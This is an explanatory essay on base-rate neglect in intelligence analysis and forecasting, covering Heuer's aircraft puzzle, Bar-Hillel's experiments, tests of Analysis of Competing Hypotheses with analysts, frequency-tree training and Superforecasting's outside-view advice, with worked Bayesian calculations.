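# Base-rate neglect in intelligence analysis and superforecasting

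## Heuer's aircraft problem: how the CIA's book teaches base rates

Base-rate neglect, or the base-rate fallacy, is the habit of judging a case by its own details while giving little or no weight to how common such cases are. A doctor commits it by treating one positive test for a rare disease as near proof that the patient has the disease. A couple commits it by opening a restaurant because they think the menu is good, without asking how many restaurants in the town have closed. Clinical psychologists warned of the error in the 1950s, and experimenters have studied it since the early 1970s. It matters particularly to intelligence analysts, because they often have to decide from a few fallible reports whether something unusual has happened or is about to happen.

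The CIA published a book for analysts with a section on avoiding base-rate neglect. Later, the Good Judgment Project, the university team that won the US intelligence community's 2011–2015 forecasting tournament, trained volunteers to start from base rates. Such teaching can succeed by one measure and fail by another, since people can know about the bias and still leave base rates out, or include them and forecast no better than before.

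*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), by CIA officer Richards Heuer, collects articles he wrote between 1978 and 1986 for the agency's analytical branch, the Directorate of Intelligence. Heuer chose experiments from cognitive psychology that seemed relevant to analysts' work and described them in plain language. He conceded that psychologists might complain that he had simplified too much, which is a fair reason to compare his account with the experiments.

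### The problem and three ways to solve it

Chapter 12, *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, contains the following puzzle. During the Vietnam War, a fighter strafes an American reconnaissance aircraft at twilight. The fighters in the area are 85 percent Vietnamese and 15 percent Cambodian. The American pilot identifies the attacker as Cambodian. The pilot had been tested under suitable flying conditions on an equal mix of Vietnamese and Cambodian fighters, and named the right country 80 percent of the time and the wrong one 20 percent of the time. How likely is it that the attacker was Cambodian?

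The 85 and 15 percent are base rates. A base rate is how often something occurs in a class of similar cases, called the comparison class, which here is jet fighters in that area. The prior probability of a hypothesis is its probability before a given piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior probability is its probability afterwards. Heuer treats "base rate" and "prior probability" as two names for one thing. They coincide in this puzzle because the base rate is the only information available before the pilot reports, but a prior can also come from elsewhere, such as last month's estimate.

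In the test, the pilot correctly identified 80 percent of the Cambodian planes. The problem is to find how likely a plane is to be Cambodian when he says it is, and that figure is very different because few of the planes in the area are Cambodian. A common wrong answer is 80 percent, which comes from assuming that because the pilot is right 80 percent of the time, he is 80 percent likely to be right now.

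Heuer shows this by having the reader imagine 100 such encounters:

| | Pilot says Vietnamese | Pilot says Cambodian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter is Vietnamese | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Fighter is Cambodian | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

The pilot says "Cambodian" 29 times and is right 12 times, or 41 percent of the time. The attacker was therefore more likely Vietnamese, even though the pilot is a fairly reliable witness. The report still matters a good deal, because it raises the probability that the attacker was Cambodian from 15 percent to 41.

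Bayes' theorem, the rule that combines a prior probability with the strength of the evidence to give a posterior, yields the same answer. Multiply the prior for Cambodian by the chance of the report if the plane was Cambodian, and divide by the total chance of getting that report from either kind of plane:

(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 = 0.41

The third route uses odds. The prior odds of Cambodian to Vietnamese are 15:85. The pilot is four times as likely to report "Cambodian" when the plane is Cambodian (80 percent) as when it is Vietnamese (20 percent). This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. Multiplying 15:85 by 4 gives 60:85, or 12:17, which is again 12 chances in 29. For the report to make a Cambodian plane more likely than a Vietnamese one, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 85:15. If the pilot errs equally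 often on both kinds of plane, he would therefore need to be right more than 85 percent of the time.

Heuer's choice to count whole planes instead of using percentages matters. Gigerenzer argued in *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?* (1996) that counts simplify the computation because they already include the base rate, so a reader needs only the 12 and the 17. In a large study he ran with Ulrich Hoffrage, people given similar problems in counts used Bayesian reasoning to reach the exact answer about half the time, without instruction. The 100 encounters may therefore be the most useful teaching in the section, though Heuer offers them only to help readers unfamiliar with probability.

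Heuer credits the aircraft problem to Frank Stech, who adapted it from a question that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised in 1972. Like Heuer, Stech applied psychology to intelligence. He wrote a study for the US Office of Naval Research, *Estimates of Peacetime Soviet Naval Intentions*, and thanked Heuer in its preface for sharing his articles. In the original question, a taxi hits someone at night and drives off. Blue cabs make up 85 percent of the city's cabs and Green cabs 15 percent, and a witness who can tell the colours apart 80 percent of the time says that the cab was Green. Stech changed the story and kept the numbers, but experimenters have used the taxicab version.

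### Why people leave the base rate out

Heuer argues that people ignore a base rate when they see no causal link between it and the event. The make-up of the local fighter force did not cause this attack, so it seems irrelevant. In a second version of the problem, the two countries have about the same number of fighters in the area, but Vietnamese planes are involved in 85 percent of harassment incidents and Cambodian planes in 15 percent. The arithmetic is the same, but readers can now take the 85 percent figure as a sign that Vietnamese pilots tend to harass American aircraft, so they begin to wonder whether the American pilot made a mistake. According to Heuer, most people then let the two facts cancel and, without calculating, settle on roughly 50-50, which is close to the correct 41 percent.

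Heuer took this account from Maya Bar-Hillel, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and cites her article *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980). An earlier version, her 1977 report of the same title, describes the experiments at length. The US Defense Department paid for the report, and its distribution list includes the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, which published Heuer's book 22 years later.

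Bar-Hillel gave some 45 problems to about 1,500 people. Most were applicants to her university who answered during their entrance examinations, so they had good reason to try. Each person usually got one problem and about four minutes to answer it. Of the 52 people who answered the taxicab problem, 36 percent gave exactly 80 percent, which was also the median answer. Only about a tenth gave an answer close to 41 percent.

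Much of the work went into ruling out other explanations. To test whether people simply defer to an eyewitness, Bar-Hillel wrote a problem without one. In it, suicide is three times as frequent among single people aged 25 to 35 as among married people, and 80 percent of the age group is married. Participants had to estimate how many of 100 people in this group who died by suicide were single. The odds are 20:80 multiplied by 3, or 3:4, which makes about 43. The median answer was 75, which is the result of using the 3:1 ratio of suicide rates and ignoring that far more people in the group are married.

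People can use two uncertain facts together, so an inability to do so doesn't explain base-rate neglect either. When one witness, 80 percent reliable, said Green and another, 70 percent reliable, said Blue, all but one of 27 people gave an answer between 50 and 60 percent, so they were plainly using both reports. But they combined them incorrectly. When both witnesses said Green, 24 of 29 people answered 75 percent, halfway between the two reliabilities. Two independent witnesses who agree should make Green more likely than either would alone, and before the base rate is considered, they make the odds better than nine to one.

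Bar-Hillel concluded that people ignore base rates because they think they should. In her account, people rank information by how relevant it seems, disregard less relevant items in favor of more relevant ones, and combine items only when they seem about equally relevant. An item seems more relevant if it concerns the particular case or has a causal link to the outcome.

If this is right, changing the story should get people to use the base rate. In one test, a pumping station has two motors. Motor A has caused 85 percent of past breakdowns and motor B 15 percent, and after a new breakdown a device that is right four times in five points to B. The breakdown record reads as a fact about the motors, much as the harassment record reads as a fact about the Vietnamese air force. The median answer from 39 people was 40 percent. Another test kept the cab companies the same but weakened the other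 evidence. The victim saw nothing but heard an intercom, and 80 percent of Green cabs have intercoms, against 20 percent of Blue ones. The base rate was the same count of cabs that people ignore in the original problem, yet the median answer was 48 percent. Heuer does not mention the intercom result, though it bears on an analyst's work. People can use or ignore the same base rate depending on how vivid and specific the competing report is, and secret reports about a particular event tend to be both.

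The experiments support Heuer's diagnosis better than they support his figure of 50-50. The motor problem was one of five with the same numbers but different stories, and their medians ranged from 38 to 75 percent. When Bar-Hillel pooled these with the intercom problem and a companion to it, the median was 60 percent and the most common answer was still 80. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, tested the taxicab version closest to Heuer's rewording, in which the two cab companies are the same size but one company's cabs are involved in 85 percent of accidents. Answers varied widely around a median of 60 percent, so the causal wording moved the typical answer about half the distance from 80 to 41. A median near 41 also doesn't show that anyone weighed the facts properly, since splitting the difference between 15 and 80 gives 47.5.

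Bar-Hillel acknowledged that she never asked her subjects to rate relevance directly and offered no general theory of what makes a fact seem relevant. Whether a story makes a number seem more relevant is therefore a matter of intuition, and the spread among the five stories suggests that intuition is a rough guide.

Professional training does not remove the error either. Tversky and Kahneman describe a question that other researchers put to 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test for it wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has it? Almost half answered 95 percent. Only 11 of the 60 gave the right answer of about 2 percent.

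### Is 41 percent the right answer?

The puzzle omits how often each country's fighters attack. Its base rate counts the fighters in the area, but the plane in question is one that attacked, so the count gives the right prior only if the two air forces are equally prone to attack. Suppose Cambodian fighters attacked reconnaissance flights twice as often, plane for plane. The prior odds would then be 30:85 and the answer 59 percent. If they attacked a little under six times as often, the prior odds would be even, and the naive answer of 80 percent would be correct. Heuer's reworded version avoids this problem because it counts incidents. His remark that the two versions are mathematically the same therefore depends on an assumption he does not state, and readers can reasonably give the reworded version's base rate more weight than the original's.

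Choosing the reference class is even harder in real life than in a puzzle. Gigerenzer describes driving to the US consulate in Frankfurt for an HIV test, which he needed for a residence permit, and trying to work out what a positive result would mean. He knew the infection rate for German men, but he also belonged to several other classes with different rates, and Bayes' theorem does not determine which one to use.

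The pilot scored 80 percent on a sample that was half Cambodian, and the solution assumes that his error rates stay the same when Cambodian planes are scarce. A pilot who knows they are scarce might say "Cambodian" only when he has had a very clear look. Suppose his eyesight is no better than before, but he now recognises half of the Cambodian planes and mislabels 5 percent of the Vietnamese ones. In 100 encounters he would say "Cambodian" about 12 times and be right seven or eight times, so the probability that he is right when he says "Cambodian" rises to 64 percent. In 1983 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum worked out similar statistical models for the witness in the taxicab problem.

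Koehler (1996) generalized such doubts in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, arguing that researchers apply Bayes' theorem mechanically and call any departure from it an error, without checking that its assumptions hold or asking how their subjects understood the task. He also disputed the finding that people neglect base rates. On his reading of the literature, people almost always use them to some degree, and use them more when the rates are reliable or learned from experience. The philosopher Isaac Levi, replying in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), thought that even Koehler had paid too little attention to the difference between being permitted to adopt a base rate as one's probability and being required to.

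Bar-Hillel had already answered the objection about the pilot's error rates in a footnote. Researchers state a witness's accuracy as the share of each colour correctly named because that figure is a stable property of the witness, whatever the mix of cabs. This is more convincing for a mechanical device than for a pilot whose briefing has told him what to expect. But even if the objection holds, the popular answer of 80 percent is correct only if the pilot is about 23 times as likely to report a Cambodian plane when the plane is Cambodian as when it is Vietnamese, and the test showed a ratio of only four.

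The pattern of answers is stronger evidence against the objectors. If people answered 80 percent because they had made subtle allowances for the witness or the comparison class, their answers should change when the base rate does. In earlier experiments that Bar-Hillel reviews, researchers changed the majority colour's share from 85 percent to 60 and to 50, and the typical answer still matched the witness's accuracy. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the witness from the story, almost everyone answered 15 percent, which suggests that people do use the base rate when they have nothing more specific to go on.

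The objections thus weaken the figure of 41 percent more than the charge of neglect. Koehler is right that "ignore" is too strong as a general description, as the motor and intercom problems show. In *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), Cynthia Thomsen and Eugene Borgida likewise found his critique persuasive on the whole, but wanted to keep both the laboratory experiments and Bayes' theorem as a standard. Most of a working analyst's job, though, is settling the assumptions these problems leave unstated, such as which class the event belongs to and whether a source that was reliable in one setting is reliable in another.

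### Base rates that nobody supplies

Heuer knew that the puzzle was artificial in stating the base rate, which few real problems do. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes for the claim that people are even less likely to use a base rate they must infer or look up, and then offers himself as an example.

Heuer's example is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. He would estimate four weeks for a research project based on the length of the report, the available sources, the difficulty of the subject and an allowance for interruptions. He almost never finished on time, and the book itself took twice as long as he had expected. He knew his record but kept estimating the same way, because he had the details of the new project in front of him and the record of the old ones seemed irrelevant.

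The passage is honest but slightly awkward in a training text, because Heuer had read the research and explained it to others for years, and still did not use his own base rate. Earlier in the same chapter, in a discussion of anchoring (the pull of a starting figure on later estimates), he notes that warning people about a bias often fails to remove it.

The chapter says little about what an analyst should do instead. Heuer does not explain how to choose a comparison class, where to look for past cases, how many are enough, or what to do when two plausible classes give different rates. He also writes, some pages before the aircraft problem, that most intelligence judgments concern one-of-a-kind situations to which no statistical probability can be assigned. A reader who takes that literally may wonder where an analyst would get base rates. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of the CIA's analytical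 branch, wrote in the book's foreword that the agency could train people to recognise such mental obstacles and to develop procedures that offset them. Heuer helps analysts recognise base-rate neglect but offers little procedure for offsetting it. The book's best-known procedure, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which an analyst rates each piece of evidence against each hypothesis, is in a different chapter.

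A short procedure would have covered his own case. He could have listed his last ten projects, divided the actual time for each by the planned time, and multiplied his new estimate by the typical ratio. If the book was typical, an estimate of four weeks would have become eight.

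## Tests of base-rate use among intelligence analysts

Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) compares several explanations of the same evidence. In 2004, after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons, the US Congress required structured techniques of this kind in intelligence work, and both American and British manuals for analysts include ACH. None of its steps involves starting from a base rate, although ACH would be a natural place to teach analysts to do so.

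### The eight steps of ACH

Heuer designed the technique against a different error. Analysts tend to pick the answer that looks likeliest, find that the evidence fits it, and stop there, without noticing that the same evidence fits other answers too. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* uses an invented example about whether Iraq would retaliate after the US bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. The analyst works through eight steps:

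1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and any expected signs that are missing.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant.
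4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and delete evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Rank the hypotheses by the evidence against them. The one with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely.
6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few items that could be wrong or misleading.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses.
8. List future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

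In the Iraqi example, the analyst discards Saddam Hussein's public statements at step 4, because Saddam might say the same thing whatever he intended. At step 5, the analyst gives little weight to supporting evidence, because almost any reasonable hypothesis has a long list of it.

The analyst never writes down how often governments retaliate after a strike like this one. Heuer comes close in step 3, where he suggests that analysts might replace the pluses and minuses with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' theorem needs both that probability and a prior. In step 5, every hypothesis starts with the same count, which amounts to assuming that all of them were equally likely beforehand.

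Step 2 of ACH lets analysts list anything that bears on the judgment, so they could enter the base rate as a row of the matrix, but it would add a minus or two at most, whether the hypothesis describes one case in five or one in a thousand. Heuer also insists that the analyst, not the matrix, makes the decision, which leaves room for base rates but doesn't prompt anyone to think of them. His closing checklist for analysts, in *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, recommends the matrix and a general watch for cognitive biases. It does not mention base rates, though it comes only two chapters after his warning about neglecting them.

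### The four tribes

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the technique (ACH) on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months in the job. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive half a day of ACH training and use the technique on the task. The others received the training afterwards and could approach the task as they liked.

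The analysts had to judge which of four tribes in an imaginary region a captured man came from. The Acanda make up 5 percent of the population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. A government had chosen the man at random, questioned him under a truth serum and learned twelve facts about him. The analysts also knew how common each trait was in each tribe. For example, the man is under 40, as are 90 percent of the Conda and Dengo but only 10 percent of the Acanda and Bango. Because the government picked him at random, the tribes' shares of the population are the right priors. Population shares were open to doubt as priors in Heuer's puzzle, where one country's fighters might have been more willing to attack.

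Dhami and colleagues checked the analysts' written work for use of the base rates. Thirteen of the 25 untrained analysts had used them, but only three of the 25 who used ACH had, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate in identifying the correct tribe, the Conda. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose it, as did 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

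The count of three may be a little low, because the ACH group wrote on a sheet that took them through the eight steps, and someone could have thought about the base rates without finding a place to record them. The experiment also tested ACH as analysts practise it, which differs slightly from Heuer's design. Only five of the 25 ranked the tribes on inconsistent evidence alone, as their training required, and 19 also counted the supporting evidence.

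### What the base rates contribute

Calculating the correct answer starts with the chance that a member of each tribe would match the captured man on all twelve traits. This is the product of the chances for each trait, assuming, as the researchers did, that the traits are independent within a tribe. For the Acanda, it is about nine in a million. Multiplying each tribe's figure by its share of the population, then dividing by the sum of these products for all four tribes, gives the last column below. The column before it leaves out the base rates by treating the tribes as equal in size.

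| Tribe | Share of population | Matches per million members | Probability with equal base rates | Probability with true base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 9.3 | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 4.1 | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 8.5 | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 3.8 | 15% | 31% |

In a region of 100 million people, about 46 Acanda, 82 Bango, 256 Conda and 171 Dengo would match the man on everything. The Acanda fit the evidence best, but there are so few of them that they are the least likely tribe, and the Dengo move from last place to second. A government would most want to know whether the man belongs to one of the hostile tribes, the Acanda and the Conda. The chance that he does is 54 percent with the base rates and 69 percent without them.

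However, naming the right tribe is a poor test of whether an analyst used the base rates. Without them, the Acanda lead the Conda by only three points, so a small error can produce the right answer. Few analysts did the multiplication. Eight analysts in the untrained group added up the percentages for each tribe, or did something similar, and correct addition gives the Acanda and the Conda 570 points each.

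ACH does no better on this problem. If an analyst enters a minus wherever fewer than half of a tribe would match the man, the Acanda, Bango and Conda tie with five minuses each, and the Dengo, who are actually the second most likely, come last with seven. Of the 25 ACH analysts, 20 did produce rankings with ties. An extra row for population, with a minus for each of the two smallest tribes, would have put the Conda ahead, so the workaround through step 2 would have helped here.

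The researchers also asked for a probability for each tribe and measured how far it was from the correct one. The average error was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random answers would have produced an average error of 0.33. An analyst who ignored all twelve traits and gave the four base rates as answers would have had an average error of about 0.10, and one who gave every tribe 25 percent would have had an average error of 0.13.

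Much of the error was unrelated to base rates. Each analyst's four probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the other. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's figures to add up to 100, the average error across both groups fell from 0.23 to 0.15 and the gap between the groups almost disappeared. So the untrained analysts used base rates more, but with little visible gain in accuracy. Dhami and colleagues do not report whether the 13 analysts who used base rates were the ones who chose the Conda. It is plausible that many analysts noticed the base rates but had no sound way of combining them with the other numbers.

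ACH did make analysts much better at rating which traits were informative. The correlation between their ratings and the traits' actual value was 0.68, against 0.17 for the untrained group. But within the ACH group, analysts who rated the traits well gave no more accurate probabilities than those who rated them badly.

One objection is that real analysts never receive a complete set of hypotheses and exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are harder, with evidence that may be missing, ambiguous or deceptive, and that they see no reason why a technique that fails to help on an easy problem should help on a harder one. This reply is only partly convincing. One purpose of ACH is to make analysts consider hypotheses they would otherwise miss, and a task that supplies all four cannot test that. The reply is stronger on base rates, because nearly half of the untrained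 group left them out even with the figures in front of them. Dawes's warning about base rates that people must look up suggests that analysts would do worse on the job.

### A lesson in frequency trees

If analysts struggle to combine the numbers, it makes sense to teach them how. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, had already taught 43 trainees at the Canadian Forces School of Military Intelligence to draw frequency trees, which are a branching version of Heuer's 100 encounters.

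Mandel illustrates the idea with breast screening. The tree's first two branches divide 1,000 women aged 40 into 10 who have cancer and 990 who do not. The test detects 80 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 9.6 percent of healthy women, so the next branches show 8 true positives and 95 false positives. Of the 103 women who test positive, 8 have cancer, which is just under 8 percent. Drawing the tree requires the base rate, because the first split depends on it. Most of the trainees learned the method on a problem about detecting insurgents, and the senior class learned it on medical problems.

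The trainees solved eight problems before the lesson and eight more immediately after it. In each, they learned whether a "mystery person" from Group A or Group B had some attribute, such as being a smoker, and how common that attribute was in each group. They then estimated the probability that the person belonged to each group. The two probabilities should add up to 1, since the person had to belong to one group or the other. Their sum averaged 0.91 before the lesson and 0.99 after it. Excluding three trainees who had answered "50-50" to most of the early problems, the share whose probabilities added up to 1 on all eight problems rose from 54 to 83 percent.

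Mandel suspected that the trainees' mistakes came from the inverse fallacy, confusing the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. In one of his problems, 42 percent of Group A and 2 percent of Group B have an attribute, and so does the mystery person. The groups are the same size, so the chance that the person belongs to Group A is 42/44, or 95 percent. Someone who commits the inverse fallacy answers 42 percent for A and 2 percent for B, which add up to 44 percent instead of 100.

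The inverse fallacy is easy to confuse with base-rate neglect. Both errors give 80 percent in Heuer's puzzle, so the answer does not show which one a person made. In the screening example, ignoring the rarity of cancer gives 89 percent, while the inverse fallacy gives 80. The difference matters for teaching, because telling people to remember the base rate will not help them much if they have misunderstood the other probability they were given.

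The results only partly support Mandel's suspicion. Before the lesson, the two probabilities added up to 0.83 on average in cases where the inverse fallacy would make the total less than 1. They added up to 0.99, almost exactly the correct total, in cases where the fallacy would make it more than 1.

The lesson seems to have made the trainees' judgments more coherent, but the study cannot show that it made them use base rates. Every problem divided the population equally between the two groups, so the base rates cancelled out and a trainee who ignored them could have scored full marks. The study also had no control group, and the second set of problems reused the numbers of the first in a different order with new attributes, so some of the gain could have come from practice. Mandel did not retest the trainees later. He cites earlier experiments in which people taught with frequency diagrams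 did as well after five weeks or three months as they had at first, but those learners were not intelligence analysts. Some Canadian intelligence courses have since adopted the lesson. Mandel thought Bayes' theorem was of limited use to analysts for the time being, because their evidence is rarely quantified.

### Training games and official guidance

The US intelligence community's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, has also funded training against bias in general. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), a study it funded, tested computer games of about an hour and videos of about half an hour. One game and one video dealt with representativeness, the habit of judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, which can lead people to overlook base rates. Among other remedies, they taught people to consider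 base rates. In an experiment that 238 people in Pittsburgh completed, both the game and the video greatly reduced this bias, and the effect was still large 12 weeks later.

This is better evidence of lasting change than the Canadian study offers, but it is less specific to base rates, because Morewedge and colleagues report a single score for representativeness. The game also taught that large samples are more reliable than small ones and that two events together cannot be more likely than either alone, so players could have improved their scores without using base rates any more than before. The players were members of the public. Everyone received either the game or the video, so there was no untrained comparison group.

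Official guidance has changed less than the research. The British manual, *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts* (2013), contains a version of ACH that Dhami and colleagues describe as a significant departure from the original. Analysts score each piece of evidence from 0 to 4 for how likely it would be if a hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. This is closer to Bayes' theorem than Heuer's count of minuses because supporting evidence now matters, but every hypothesis still starts from zero, however rare it is. The CIA still offers Heuer's book on its website. *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025), which the agency published there in September, calls Heuer's work "widely influential today".

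In the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), an expert committee objected that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) ignores how plausible each hypothesis was at the outset. It recommended that all analysts learn basic probability theory, and argued that they could, since students of business and public health routinely do. It also disagreed with the National Intelligence Council, which had declined to put numbers on its judgments because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". An analyst can start from a rough range, but cannot apply a base rate without putting some figure on the hypothesis.

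## Superforecasting's advice to start from the base rate

Unlike ACH, *Superforecasting* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, advises forecasters to start from the base rate. Tetlock helped lead the Good Judgment Project, and the book describes the habits of its superforecasters, the best-performing 2 percent of participants in a given year.

In the book's best-known example, the reader has to guess whether a family called the Renzettis owns a pet. According to the passage that Econlib (2015) quotes, superforecasters would first find out what share of American households own a pet, which a quick search puts at about 62 percent. They would then adjust that figure up or down using the many details given about the Renzettis, though it is tempting to start with those details.

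The example leaves the size of the adjustment to judgment, but we can calculate it with Bayes' theorem. Suppose the Renzettis have a young child, and young children are one and a half times as common in households with pets as in those without. The odds that the Renzettis have a pet then rise from 62:38 to 93:38, which is a probability of 71 percent.

The book takes the terms "outside view" and "inside view" from Kahneman. Taking the outside view means judging a case by the record of its comparison class, while taking the inside view means judging it by its own details. Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It* retells how Kahneman learned the difference while working on a textbook for Israeli schools. His team expected to finish in two or three years. When pressed, they realised that similar teams had taken about seven years and that many had never finished. Their own textbook took eight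 years. Heuer made the same mistake with his own book.

### Why the order matters

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer whichever piece of information comes first, but people's estimates often depend on the order because people adjust too little from the first number they consider. Heuer warned analysts about this tendency, known as anchoring. Tetlock and Gardner describe the same tendency in a passage reproduced in Principus' *Philip Tetlock, Dan Gardner* (2022), and conclude that a bad anchor can easily produce a bad estimate. They recommend choosing a better anchor, which is more practical than trying not to have one.

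Starting from the base rate can reduce the error when people adjust too little. In Heuer's aircraft problem, the correct answer is 41 percent. Someone who starts at the base rate of 15 percent and moves only half as far as they should ends at 28 percent, which is 13 points too low. The same half adjustment from the pilot's 80 percent ends at about 60 percent, almost 20 points too high.

Starting from the base rate has an advantage when the base rate is the stronger evidence. Here it favours a Vietnamese plane by nearly six to one, while the pilot's report favours a Cambodian one by only four to one. If the pilot were right 95 percent of the time, the correct probability that the plane was Cambodian would be 77 percent. A person who adjusted only halfway towards that answer would then get closer by starting from the pilot's report, reaching 86 percent, than by starting from the base rate,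 reaching 46 percent. The advice to start from the base rate therefore assumes that the details of a case are usually weaker evidence than they seem.

Some evidence supports starting from the base rate. In Tetlock's earlier, smaller study of expert forecasters, which ran from 1987 to 2003, simple extrapolations from past data beat all the human forecasters, according to Kokotajlo (2019) in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that revisits the same data, argues that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, but agrees that specialists had trouble beating base rates when they forecast changes of leader.

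Econlib goes further than the book and argues that most people would forecast better if they ignored the news and used only base rates. Its evidence is the blogger's record of winning bets, a small sample of questions he picked himself. Kokotajlo doubts that base rates alone would have won the tournament. About half of the project's forecasters had learned to use comparison classes, and presumably some relied on them heavily, yet the project's combined forecast did at least as well as its best individuals. The inference is loose, but it fits the book's advice to adjust the base rate.

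### From a yearly rate to a forecast

Most forecasting questions have a deadline, so forecasters need to convert an annual base rate to the period the question covers. In a 2019 tournament, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues compare two of the answers in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's character and his need for attention when he feels ignored. The other noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017.

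The second forecaster's fact is enough for a rough estimate. By June 2019 at least a year and a half had passed since the last launch. Counting that launch as one event in a year and a half gives a rate of 0.67 a year. The question covers 103 days, or 0.28 of a year. The chance of at least one launch is then:

1 − exp(−rate × time) = 1 − exp(−0.67 × 0.28) = 0.17

The formula comes from the chance that there is no launch. If we divide the 103 days into many short slices, each with the same tiny chance of a launch, the chance of no launch in the whole period is the product of the chances of no launch in each slice. As the slices get shorter, this product approaches exp(−rate × time). Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one launch.

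The first forecaster then takes the inside view. Suppose the forecaster has good reason to think that Kim feels ignored, and that signs of this are twice as likely in the run-up to a launch as at other times. The odds double from 17:83 to 34:83, so the final forecast is 29 percent.

The weak point is the choice of period. The rate of 0.67 rests almost entirely on the quiet stretch after 2017. If ten such launches took place in 2017, a forecaster who started counting in January of that year would get ten in two and a half years, or four a year. The formula then gives 68 percent before any adjustment. Multiplying the rate by the time would give 113 percent, which is why the formula is needed. The forecast depends much more on whether 2017 and 2019 belong in the same class than on Kim's mood. The formula also assumes that the rate is steady and that one launch does not make another more likely,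 which is doubtful when a government tests missiles in series.

Forecasters can also run the same formula backwards to check a forecast. A tournament participant commented on Econlib that other people would put the chance of a violent military confrontation in the South China Sea at 20 percent for the next month or two, when he thought it was about 2 percent. A 20 percent chance over two months implies more than one confrontation a year, while a 2 percent chance implies one every eight years, and anyone can compare those rates with the record.

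A base rate drawn from a single past event is fragile. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) illustrates the outside view with the chance of war between the two Koreas. They last fought about 50 years ago, so the chance per decade should be no more than about 20 percent. The war stopped in 1953, 63 years before the review, which lowers the figure to 15 percent. That error is small, but the method can produce much larger ones. Counting the September 11 attacks as one event in the period since 1968 gives a 63 percent chance of at least one attack of that size in the period. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) used a global database of attacks of many sizes to model how rare the largest ones are, and put the chance at 11 to 35 percent, still a wide range despite far more data.

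### Choosing the comparison class

*Superforecasting* treats uniqueness as a matter of degree, although analysts often object that their question has no precedent. *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, published by Good Judgment, the company Tetlock co-founded, says that superforecasters look for comparison classes even for the hunt for the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony or the standoff between Greece's new government and its creditors. They ask how often things of this sort happen in situations of this sort.

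This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that no class exists. It is less help to someone who can think of five.

The advice can also lead a forecaster to invent a base rate. The tournament asked whether French or Swiss investigators would find elevated levels of polonium in the exhumed body of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. There is no useful record of similar exhumations. In a passage that Commoncog quotes, Tetlock reasons that the chance is at least 20 percent, because the courts must have seen some grounds for suspicion, and no more than 80 percent, because evidence that clear would have come out before the burial. He takes the midpoint, 50 percent, as his outside view.

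The reasoning may be sensible, but it doesn't use a frequency. Other plausible limits, such as 5 and 60 percent, would have moved the starting point to about 33 percent. The superforecaster Bill Flack then lists the ways the answer could be yes, which is the more useful part of the example. Israel could have poisoned Arafat, his Palestinian enemies could have, or someone could have contaminated the remains afterwards. Each possibility can be researched, and listing them keeps the forecaster from answering the easier question of whether Israel did it.

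Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks people use the outside view far beyond what the evidence supports. His *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) starts with experiments in which the outside view clearly works. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. A forecaster who knew this should ignore a student's explanation of why this time will be different, because there are many past cases and they resemble one another about as closely as they resemble the new one.

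Yudkowsky's contrasting case is the arrival of AI that can improve itself. One contributor to the forum LessWrong grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true, and dismissed it. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the rise of farming and of industry, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky could group it with the origin of life and conclude that nearly everyone's forecasts are too tame. He calls it "reference class tennis" when people each choose the comparison class, or reference class, that suits a conclusion they had already reached by other means.

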